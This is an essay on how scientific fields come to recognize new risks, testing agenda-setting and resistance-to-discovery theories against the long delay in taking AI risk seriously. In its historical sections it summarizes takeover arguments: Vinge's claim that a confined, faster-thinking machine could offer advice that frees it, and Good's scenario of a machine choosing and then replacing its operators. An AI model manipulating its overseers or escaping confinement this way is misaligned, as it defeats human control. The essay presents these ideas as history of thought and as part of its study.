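# How scientific fields come to recognize new risks: agenda-setting and epistemic-community theories, tested on the warnings about machine intelligence

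## The warnings, the long delay and what needs explaining

A scientific field usually recognizes a new danger gradually. A few people describe a possible harm, sometimes decades before anyone can measure it, while most of their colleagues keep working on other things. Many such warnings prove mistaken and disappear, but some lead to dedicated research programs, grants and government offices. Two groups of scholars have tried to explain why recognition can take so long: political scientists who study agenda setting, the process by which some problems get attention and others don't, and sociologists who study how scientists respond to unwelcome claims.

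Machine intelligence is one of the better-documented cases of a field coming to recognize a new risk. Machine-intelligence risk, or AI risk, is the danger that machines at least as capable as people act against human interests and escape human control. The mathematician Alan Turing described it on British radio in 1951. The first organization concerned with it opened in 2000, computer scientists took it up as a research problem in the 2010s, and governments set up offices to deal with it in 2023. "Recognition" here means a field's acceptance, which can be partial, that a risk is real enough to need its own research, money and organizations.

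### What Turing, Good and Vinge argued

Turing spoke about thinking machines on two BBC programs in 1951. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) discusses the first talk, given on May 15, using its surviving transcript. Turing argued that a digital computer can stand in for any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a sort of machine, a computer with the right program will behave like a brain. He added that people who give a machine its orders need not know what will come of them. In the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), written for a BBC discussion program, Turing said that once machines could learn, he expected them to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. He said almost nothing about how they would do so.

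I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He took for granted that each improvement would leave the next one about as easy to find, which the explosion requires. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

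Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a collection of early statements on the subject, quotes Good writing in 1959 that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. It also quotes Good in 1970 on why an off switch might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good's remedy was to attend to the machine's "motivation".

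Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, took up Good's argument at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and gave a range of 2005 to 2030. The "singularity" is the point past which existing ideas about human affairs no longer apply. Vinge complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences", and most of what Vinge added concerns why control would fail. He argued that a machine locked in a room, but thinking a million times faster than its keepers, could surely use years of its own time to come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it weaker, so competition would favor machines without them, and a ban would only ensure that somebody else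 built one first. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible results, but thought that people could still influence how the change began.

A later word for Good's machine is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

### The record, 1951 to 2023

Most of the dates here come from the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023).

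| Year | Years after Turing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 0 | Alan Turing tells BBC listeners to expect machines to take control at some stage |
| 1960 | 9 | Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, publishes "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" |
| 1965 | 14 | I. J. Good describes the intelligence explosion |
| 1993 | 42 | Vernor Vinge forecasts the singularity and argues that confinement will fail |
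| 2000 | 49 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |
| 2005 | 54 | Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2014 | 63 | Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | 64 | Many AI researchers sign an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial |
| 2023 | 72 | Heads of the leading AI companies and prominent researchers sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI |

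The 2023 statement is one sentence long. Its signatories, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, in the wording given in *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?*

### A ladder of recognition

These events required different kinds of commitment. A radio talk takes its speaker an evening, while an institute has to pay salaries every month. Recognition can be divided into five ascending levels.

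1. A mention. Somebody with standing names the risk in public, and nothing need follow. AI risk reached this rung in 1951, and Wiener, Good and Vinge each put it there again.
2. A debate inside the field. Researchers answer one another about whether the risk is real. Wiener's article drew a reply in 1960, and AI researchers discussed the subject at a meeting in 1972, but a lasting debate dates from Bostrom's book and the open letter, in 2014 and 2015.
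3. A standing group. Some people make the risk their continuing work, in an organization that outlives any one article. The Singularity Institute did so from 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005.
4. Paid research. Funders pay for work on the risk as a regular line of research. The foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, one of its focus areas in 2016, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI.
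5. Government action. States commit offices, money or law. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries signed a declaration there, and Britain and the United States launched AI safety institutes.

AI risk climbed the ladder out of order. The first standing groups formed outside computer science, more than a decade before the lasting debate inside it, and private donors such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn supported them before any large foundation took an interest. This order matters for testing theories. An account of why journal reviewers reject strange claims bears on the second rung but may not help explain the third, since starting a nonprofit doesn't require a reviewer's approval.

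A field can also reach the second rung and keep disagreeing there while governments act. The day after the 2023 statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that the harms of existing systems should come first, partly because people can reduce them now.

### Three agendas

An agenda is the short list of problems that a group is attending to at a given time. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) define it as a set of issues ranked by importance at one moment. The public agenda is what ordinary people worry about, the scientific agenda is what researchers work on, and the governmental agenda is what officials are seriously considering.

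Rogers and colleagues showed how far these can diverge. For the United States from June 1981 to December 1988, they tracked public attention to AIDS through 110 national opinion polls, governmental attention through federal spending, and scientific attention through the monthly number of journal articles. They also counted 6,694 stories in three newspapers and on three television networks, because the news media have their own agenda, which helps set the public's. The first scientific report of the disease appeared in June 1981, but heavy news coverage began only four years later. The six outlets together ran about 14 stories a month before July 1985 and about 143 a month afterwards. The increase came around the time the actor Rock Hudson disclosed his illness and an Indiana school tried to keep out an infected boy, Ryan White.

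The scientific agenda developed differently. Journalists drop a problem when nothing new happens and return to it when an event lets them tell the story differently. Rogers and colleagues argue that researchers keep working on a problem until they reach some sort of resolution. This fairly describes research on a disease with a virus to find, but it explains little about how a problem first gets onto the scientific agenda when there is no virus and there are no patients.

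Turing's warning reached only the public agenda, and had little effect there. His May talk went out on the BBC's highbrow Third Programme, where a typical broadcast reached about 90,000 people, according to Jones, who found just one review. The reviewer, Martin Armstrong, objected to the idea of a thinking machine as a misuse of words and was not frightened by it. The BBC did take a strong interest in computers themselves, and broadcast 24 talks on them and related subjects between 1946 and 1956. Anyone who had seen the film *The Terminator* (1984) was familiar with the idea of a takeover by machines years before it became a research topic.

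In 2023 the three agendas still did not match. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April article for *New Scientist*, Krueger (2023) described a White House press secretary laughing at a question about AI killing everyone, and asked why so many AI researchers still downplayed the danger. By November the American government had signed the Bletchley declaration.

Attention can pass from one agenda to another on some aspects of an issue but not others. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports a 2024 study by Schiff of how attention to AI on social media affects the US Congress. Lawmakers' attention followed public attention on AI's economic effects but not on its ethical implications.

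### Theories made for governments

Most theories of how problems win attention come from the study of governments. Signé's review covers the main ones: John Kingdon on how problems, solutions and politics come together, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones on long periods of stability interrupted by sudden change, and Thomas Birkland on disasters and other focusing events. All three are about how issues reach officials. DeLeo and Chow (2024), in *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures*, note that Kingdon's framework began as an account of national government, particularly the US Congress. Few studies have tested it even in American state legislatures.

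Applying such theories to a scientific field takes several assumptions. One is that attention is scarce there too, which is easy to grant, since a doctoral student who picks one problem gives up another. It is harder to assume that somebody plays the part of the legislator. Journal editors, conference committees, hiring departments and funders come closest, but they decide separately, and no vote places a problem on the agenda of computer science. Researchers have to infer its arrival from papers, jobs and grants. Electoral politics also needs a counterpart, and the nearest is the mood and finances of the discipline. In AI these have swung sharply. Funding and confidence collapsed after failed promises in the 1970s and again around 1990, and such periods are called AI winters.

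Rogers and colleagues could compare news coverage of AIDS with the official case count. Nobody could count machine takeovers, so a theory that starts from a visible and worsening condition lacks the evidence it needs here. Kingdon's framework may suit this case better than most. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory of decisions under ambiguity, where people can think of the same problem in more than one way, and that fits AI risk well. It also grew out of Cohen, March and Olsen's 1972 model of choice in organizations generally. But the framework is so flexible that almost any history can look like a confirmation. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) ask whether it can become more than a flexible metaphor, with causes that a researcher can identify precisely. Their question becomes more pressing when researchers use loose stand-ins for "legislator" and "politics".

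### Why so late, and why then

Why recognition took so long and why it finally came are separate questions, and a good answer to one may be useless for the other. Suppose AI researchers ignored the risk because it sounded like science fiction. It sounded like science fiction in both 1965 and 2005, so that reason alone cannot explain why recognition had come by 2015. Either the stigma weakened, which itself needs explaining, or something else outweighed it. Similarly, a leap in what machines could do might explain why researchers began to worry in the 2010s, but not why the subject had no standing group in the 1970s. In 1970 Good proposed an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The Singularity Institute opened in 2000.

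The word "delay" also assumes that the risk should have been recognized earlier, which is disputable. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. Burden and colleagues, who take the risk seriously, call that skepticism perfectly reasonable for its time, because the early arguments had no formal framework or observations to support them. Vinge conceded that it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before computers matched the power of the brain. Good argued that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the consequences would be so large that it was not too soon to think about them. That argument would have justified a few salaries in 1970 as a hedge, but not a large program.

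Not everyone ignored the warnings. *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*, a 2020 forum post, describes the common impression that researchers from the 1940s to the 1980s hardly cared, but allows that they may have cared without the questioner knowing it. Some clearly did. In a 1951 BBC series, the computing pioneers Douglas Hartree, Max Newman and Turing disagreed about whether a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, a question close to the root of the control problem. In 1979 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the difficulty of matching the goals of very intelligent machines to human ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec took the danger seriously without wanting to slow down. He wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but recommended building them anyway because a more capable civilization would cope better with asteroids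 and plagues.

Muehlhauser looked for the first appearance of each idea, and one reader objected that the resulting list was cherry-picked and left out the skeptics. A list made this way can show that someone had an idea, but not how many colleagues heard it or how they responded. Between 1951 and 1993, people who raised the subject gave talks, wrote articles and passages in books, and held a meeting, but neither Muehlhauser's list nor the *Timeline of AI safety* records a standing group from those years.

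## Competition for limited attention

One explanation for the missing group is that its potential members were busy with other dangers. Attention is limited, so a warning can fail without anybody refuting it.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to a domestic problem follows a regular five-stage course that has little to do with how bad the problem is. Downs was writing when concern about the environment had risen much faster than the environment had changed.

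1. The pre-problem stage. A bad condition exists and some experts may be alarmed, but the public isn't. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when the public notices.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Often because of a dramatic event, people become alarmed and also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. Realizing the cost. A solution turns out to need a great deal of money and sacrifices from large groups, some of whom benefit from the problem's causes. Cars produce smog and traffic jams, but they also let millions of people get around.
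4. Gradual decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. The post-problem stage. The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programs that date from its peak mostly survive, so attention and effort stay higher than in the first stage.

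Downs thought only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle. These usually harm a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack exciting qualities or have lost them.

AI risk fits the first half of the cycle badly because it was still only a forecast and because a revolt of the machines is an exciting idea. Downs also said little about how long the first stage lasts, or about what ends it beyond dramatic events or "other reasons". So the cycle provides a label for the decades after 1951 but doesn't explain them.

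The fifth stage is more useful, and there is some evidence for it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. (Their last "decade" runs to mid-1982, which slightly inflates the later figures.) An issue that has already received attention therefore keeps staff and budgets that an issue yet to receive it doesn't have. In the 1970s and 1980s, federal offices dealt with worries about defense and energy, but no organization of any kind dealt with worries about machine takeover.

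### Public arenas

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) offered a different model in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*. They define public arenas as the places where people present and argue over social problems, including newspapers, films, courts, legislatures, foundations, professional societies and the research community. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can handle at once. For example, a newspaper has limited space, and a congressional committee has limited time for hearings. Individuals have limits too, because most of their time and sympathy goes to their own affairs.

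Far more problems exist than the arenas can hold, so editors, committee chairs and grant officers have to choose. Hilgartner and Bosk called the regularities in these choices principles of selection. Dramatic and novel problems have an advantage, so a problem's promoters have to keep finding new ways to present it. Problems also do better if they touch a deep cultural concern and don't offend powerful interests. People who work in one arena watch the others, so a newspaper story can prompt a hearing, and the hearing gives the newspapers another story. Through this feedback, a few problems can come to dominate many arenas at once. Geels and Penna (2015) summarize the result as a hierarchy, with a handful of "celebrity" problems at the top, a larger number that professionals and activists keep alive, and most problems at the margins.

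In Downs's cycle, an issue rises and falls mainly because of the cost of solving it and the public's boredom, and rival issues only hasten the decline. Hilgartner and Bosk made displacement central to their model, in which an issue can fail to get any public attention because other issues already take up the limited supply. Their model is therefore the better candidate for explaining why so little followed from the warnings of Turing, Wiener and Good.

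### The crowding-out argument

Applied to machine intelligence, the argument has three premises:

1. The arenas that could have taken up AI risk had room for only a few dangers connected with computers.
2. From the 1950s to the 1980s nearer dangers filled that room: lost jobs, computers in nuclear command, government data banks and missile defense.
3. AI risk was competing for the same room, and would have got some of it if the nearer dangers had been absent.

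If all three are true, AI risk went unrecognized because other worries got there first.

The psychological version of the first premise is the "finite pool of worry", an idea associated with the psychologist Elke Weber, which holds that people can only worry so much, so more worry about one threat means less about another. Some evidence from recessions supports it, as concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States after 2008. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a stronger test. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. People thought climate change as serious as before on three of four measures, and the average on the fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. But the share of British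 tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent to 0.064 percent. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the United States, Italy and China, too, attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

Worry can even spread from one threat to another. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analyzed a 2023 telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Respondents who said the war had completely changed their lives had more than twice the odds of being highly concerned about climate-related weather as those it had affected least. A single survey with no prewar baseline can't show that the war caused the concern. But if worry were a fixed pool, the people most affected by the war should have been less concerned about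 the weather.

So the first premise holds for attention but probably not for worry. This could still matter for AI risk, because a danger that nobody discusses doesn't get a research institute, however worrying people would find it if asked. But attention in a scientific field isn't fixed either. The first computer science department in the United States opened in 1962, and by the late 1980s more than a hundred North American departments were granting doctorates. A field growing that fast had room for a few people with an unusual interest.

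The second premise has better support. Automation provoked a national argument about jobs in the 1960s. A 1965 proposal for a federal data center alarmed members of Congress and fed a debate about privacy that led to the Privacy Act of 1974. In November 1979 a training tape caused American warning computers to falsely show a large Soviet missile attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced further false alarms. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense plan that would depend on an enormous amount of software. All of these issues involved institutions, money or weapons.

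The third premise, that these worries and AI risk were rivals, is doubtful. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes fears of automation, nuclear war and machine domination growing up together. Wiener's 1960 article combined them by describing a learning machine in control of a push-button nuclear war. The machine would follow the rules of its game to a nominal victory even at the cost of human survival, while the people in charge "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a supercomputer built by an American scientist escapes control and takes over the world. Both works presented AI risk through fear of nuclear war. Hong's evidence is largely books, essays and films, so it is much better evidence of what the reading public came across than of what computer scientists chose to work on.

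### The computer scientists who did organize

Computer scientists organized around a catastrophic risk in the 1980s. In 1981 Severo Ornstein, who had helped build the ARPANET, and Laura Gould started an electronic discussion about computers and nuclear war at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. The discussion grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which incorporated in 1983. CPSR argued that nobody should rely on computers to decide whether a nuclear attack was under way, and it became a leading technical critic of Reagan's missile defense plan. It also criticized the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon program that put large sums into military AI. Terry Winograd, who had written one of the best-known AI programs of the 1970s, was a prominent member.

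This rules out the idea that computer scientists were too narrow or too comfortable to worry about the end of the world. It is weaker evidence for crowding out. The people most inclined to worry about catastrophe did already have another one to work on, but it took few people to start an organization. A few colleagues with an electronic mailing list created a national one within two years. A few others could have done the same for Good's intelligence explosion, and no editor or legislator stood in their way. In 1981, AI risk lacked people who wanted to spend their evenings on it, and carrying capacity explains that shortage only if all the suitable people were in CPSR, which never had more than a few thousand members.

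CPSR's members also had a reason besides lack of time to avoid AI risk. They argued that computers were too unreliable to trust and that the promises of AI were inflated. David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned from a missile defense advisory panel in 1985, argued that nobody could know that the system's software would work, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. One of the essays he wrote about his resignation explained why AI would not solve the problem. Anyone telling Congress in 1985 that AI was oversold would have found it awkward to add that AI might soon surpass humans. The two warnings don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine can be unreliable now and dangerously capable later, but campaigning for both would have meant persuading audiences of nearly opposite things about computers.

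CPSR knew about Wiener and in 1987 created an annual award in his name, which Parnas was the first to win. The part of Wiener's work it took up was about the social responsibility of scientists and the dangers of handing decisions to existing machines.

The best evidence against crowding out comes from the years after the Cold War. The Clinton administration closed the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1993, the year of Vinge's talk. If fear of nuclear war had been keeping attention away from AI risk, concern about AI should have grown then. Instead, CPSR turned to privacy and civil liberties on the growing internet, and its Washington office gave rise to the Electronic Privacy Information Center in 1994. The first group devoted to AI risk was not founded until 2000, and its founders did not come from CPSR. A defender of the argument can reply that privacy replaced nuclear war as the main concern.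 That is true, but it changes the explanation, because it means people kept choosing the nearer danger even when they had time for a new one.

### Does one AI danger crowd out another?

Since 2023 people have made the crowding-out argument in the other direction, saying that stories about extinction distract from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and *Big bang, low bar* (2024) examines this complaint at length.

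Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. They then rated possible outcomes of AI, and by the third experiment they rated separately whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

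Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms rose by 0.18. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only result that suggested distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests and did not reappear in the third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

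The experiments are large and the replication is reassuring, but they measure stated concern, which seems less scarce than news space or political attention. A participant can rate every danger highly, whereas a reporter or senator who picks one has to drop another. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a finite pool of worry about AI, but weak evidence about competition for news space or research grants. They also test whether a distant danger displaces near ones, while the argument about the 1950s to the 1980s requires near dangers to displace a distant one.

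### Why this issue lost, and why it later won

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If nearness is a principle of selection, it would help explain why automation, data banks and false missile alarms drew more attention than a machine that did not exist.

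Drama is also supposed to be a principle of selection, and by that measure AI risk should have done very well. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that it attracts too much attention. They compare superintelligence to the Siberian tiger, which gets far more public sympathy than an endangered mole-rat, and think the fame of Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films, draws worry away from climate change. Their argument assumes a finite pool of worry, which the pandemic studies make hard to accept. If drama wins attention, it is also unclear why AI risk won it in 2023 and not in 1985, when *The Terminator* had just been in cinemas. Feedback between arenas should have carried AI risk from film into research and government much sooner than it did.

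A supporter of the model can always say that nearness mattered more than drama in 1985 and less in 2023. Unless someone fixes the weights in advance, the principles of selection only redescribe which problems won attention. The arenas of the 2010s and early 2020s were no emptier than before. They held climate change, a pandemic, disinformation and a well-organized campaign about biased algorithms, which should have made it harder for a new problem to get in. Something about the risk, its evidence or its promoters must have changed, and Hilgartner and Bosk's model does not account for that change.

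## Premature ideas and scientists' resistance to them

The rest of science may be what changed. A claim that puzzles scientists in one decade can seem reasonable in the next, because later discoveries help them make sense of it. The two main scholarly explanations for the initial reaction are that scientists resist the new idea and that they have no way to use it.

### Barber on resistance

The sociologist Bernard Barber gave the first account in a 1961 article in *Science*, "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery". Scholars had written at length about resistance to science from churches and ideologues, and Barber thought scientists deserved the same scrutiny. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) picks out three of his sources of resistance: the science in vogue, professional specialization and the discoverer's standing. Barber also discussed religious belief, fixed ideas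 about method, and older scientists' reluctance to learn from younger ones. In one of his examples, a committee of the British Association received a paper by the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, ran into several of these obstacles when he proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and had drifted apart. His evidence included the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America, and matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists believed that continents stayed where they were, and some dismissed Wegener as an outsider. *The puzzle of scientific progress* cites his case, along with John Snow's claim that cholera spreads through water, as an example of how scientists resist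 disruptive ideas. But Wegener's critics also had a good argument, because the forces that were supposed to have moved the continents, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak, as the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated. In the 1960s, magnetic surveys showed that new crust forms at ridges on the ocean floor, and most geologists changed their minds within a few years. Barber's sources of resistance help explain why geologists treated Wegener so badly. But geologists in the 1960s were presumably just as proud of their specialty as those in 1925, so it is the new evidence that explains why they changed their minds when they did.

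The warnings about machines fit Barber's list unevenly. Low standing can't have been the obstacle, since Turing, Wiener and Good were all distinguished. In 1951 Turing predicted resistance from religious people and from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but that would be resistance to building thinking machines. It doesn't explain why people who were happy to build them ignored the danger. A clash with accepted ideas is a more promising explanation, and in 1960 a leading computer researcher defended the accepted idea in print.

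### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by arguing against the opinion that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, which many people took to mean that a machine always stays under its maker's control.

Wiener's evidence against it was a checkers program at IBM. Simple game-playing programs gave fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. The IBM program also reviewed past games and changed its weights to those that best matched winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen every factor the program could consider, but no longer had fully effective control over how it played.

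The second step in Wiener's argument was that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but that doesn't help if the machine has already finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an operator won't use a working off switch without knowing that something is wrong.

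The third step was that a machine nobody can interrupt will carry out the purpose it has, including any mistake in it. A bottle factory set for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learned that it should have stopped six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He had held this view for at least a decade. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the editor turned down. In it he gave the same warning, that machines will do what people ask and not what they ought to ask.

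Wiener also made a looser argument from slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought nobody could be completely both. He concluded that as machines became more capable, the takeover predicted by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler would come closer.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960, and called his reply a refutation. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives the central passage, in which he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or lesser ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thought otherwise, in his view, believed in magic or believed that human will is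 an illusion.

This is a good answer to the argument from slavery, which seems to assume a machine that minds being told what to do. The rest of Wiener's case doesn't assume this. The bottle factory, for example, ruins its owner by following the owner's instructions exactly.

Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions about originality. Samuel was right that the checkers program's moves came from its instructions and the games it had played, and in that sense somebody had put them in. But he could not have known the moves in advance, or the program would not have beaten him. Wiener was therefore right about how much the maker could foresee, and control depends on that.

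Samuel conceded that people need to choose the right purpose. In his example, someone who wants a house at 70 degrees in the morning should set the thermostat to 70 and not to 32, and can then sleep without worrying that the furnace will choose a different temperature. The example makes the problem look easier than it is, because the temperature of a house is a single number that the owner can check, while no single number covers what a country wants from Wiener's push-button war.

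The refutation is weakest on the question of speed, because whether anyone can stop a machine in time does not depend on whose intentions it carries out.

Samuel also allowed that machines built as networks of neuron-like elements, whose internal connections nobody would know, might be an exception. He thought they could in principle be dangerous, but the largest that anyone could then build were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain.

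Samuel's general opinion did not change. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a calmer paper that Wiener wrote in 1952, when Wiener thought computers would always be severely limited. Samuel said that Wiener had underrated computers then and had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He judged these fears "largely unjustified". That was fair for the computers of 1981, but it could not settle whether more capable machines, which nobody had built, would be dangerous.

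Samuel's reply fits Barber's account in that it defended an idea widely accepted by people in computing. Although no line of research followed, the exchange is a weak example of suppression, because *Science* printed both articles, Wiener had an international reputation, and Samuel had granted part of his argument.

### Stent on premature discoveries

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent started with results that people know about but don't build on. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), he defined a discovery as premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical (generally accepted) knowledge.

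Stent's main case was DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty worked with two strains of the bacterium that causes pneumonia, a virulent one with a protective capsule and a harmless mutant without one. When they added an extract of the virulent strain to the mutant strain, some of the mutant bacteria regained the ability to make the capsule. They purified the active substance and found that it was DNA, which implied that genes are made of DNA.

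Geneticists discussed the result but did little with it. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists made more than a passing reference to it, and that essayist doubted that the substance was pure DNA. Stent attributed this to chemists' long-held belief that DNA was a monotonous chain, like starch, that repeated the same four units in the same order. Such a molecule couldn't carry information, so geneticists couldn't get from Avery's result to a theory of the gene. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the units vary between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 percent of its DNA goes in and at least 80 percent of its protein stays outside. Geneticists responded immediately, and within months they were speculating about a genetic code.

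Stent did not blame the geneticists. He quoted the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose theory of how gases stick to solids was ridiculed in the 1910s and rediscovered in the 1950s. Polanyi thought the neglect had been unavoidable, because scientists have to presume that evidence against the accepted view is wrong or they would spend all their time on false leads. This policy does fairly little harm when it delays a discovery, as it did for about eight years with Avery's work in genetics. It is a worse policy for warnings, since a danger may arrive before the field reconsiders the warning.

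### Is "premature" only hindsight?

People usually call an idea premature after it has turned out to be right. *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (Hook, 2002), a collection of papers on Stent's idea of prematurity, starts from the question of why scientists reject some discoveries and later find them valid. A sample chosen this way leaves out all the ideas that scientists were right to reject.

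Stent replied that the criterion also works in the present. One of his examples was some psychologists' claim that extracts from trained animals could pass memories to untrained ones. Most neurophysiologists didn't bother to check it, because nothing they knew about the brain explained how a molecule could store a memory that way. Stent called the claim premature "whether true or false", and said the same of extrasensory perception.

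This answers the charge of hindsight but weakens the concept. If memory transfer and telepathy are premature, the word means only "unconnected" and does not imply that the idea will mature. That is probably the right sense for AI risk, since nobody has confirmed the danger as Hershey and Chase confirmed Avery's result.

Judging whether an idea was premature still involves some hindsight. Someone has to decide what counted as canonical at the time and how many steps are "simple", and a historian who knows the missing link can always find the gap it filled. Others have also explained the neglect differently from Stent. One of his critics blamed Avery's modest personality, and Mir and Ausloos report that Wyatt, writing in 1975, gave purely technical reasons.

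### Sleeping beauties

Citation counts can measure delayed recognition without relying on a historian's idea of what was canonical. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) defines a sleeping beauty as a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts attention, after another paper, the "prince", revives it. Of about a million papers from 1988, 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then got more than 20 in the next four. The most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans, which had no citations for about a decade, then got 64 in four years after the string theorist Joseph Polchinski cited it. *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) also found such papers to be very rare. Only 60 of 450,000 papers from 1980 had few citations for five years and many in the following 15.

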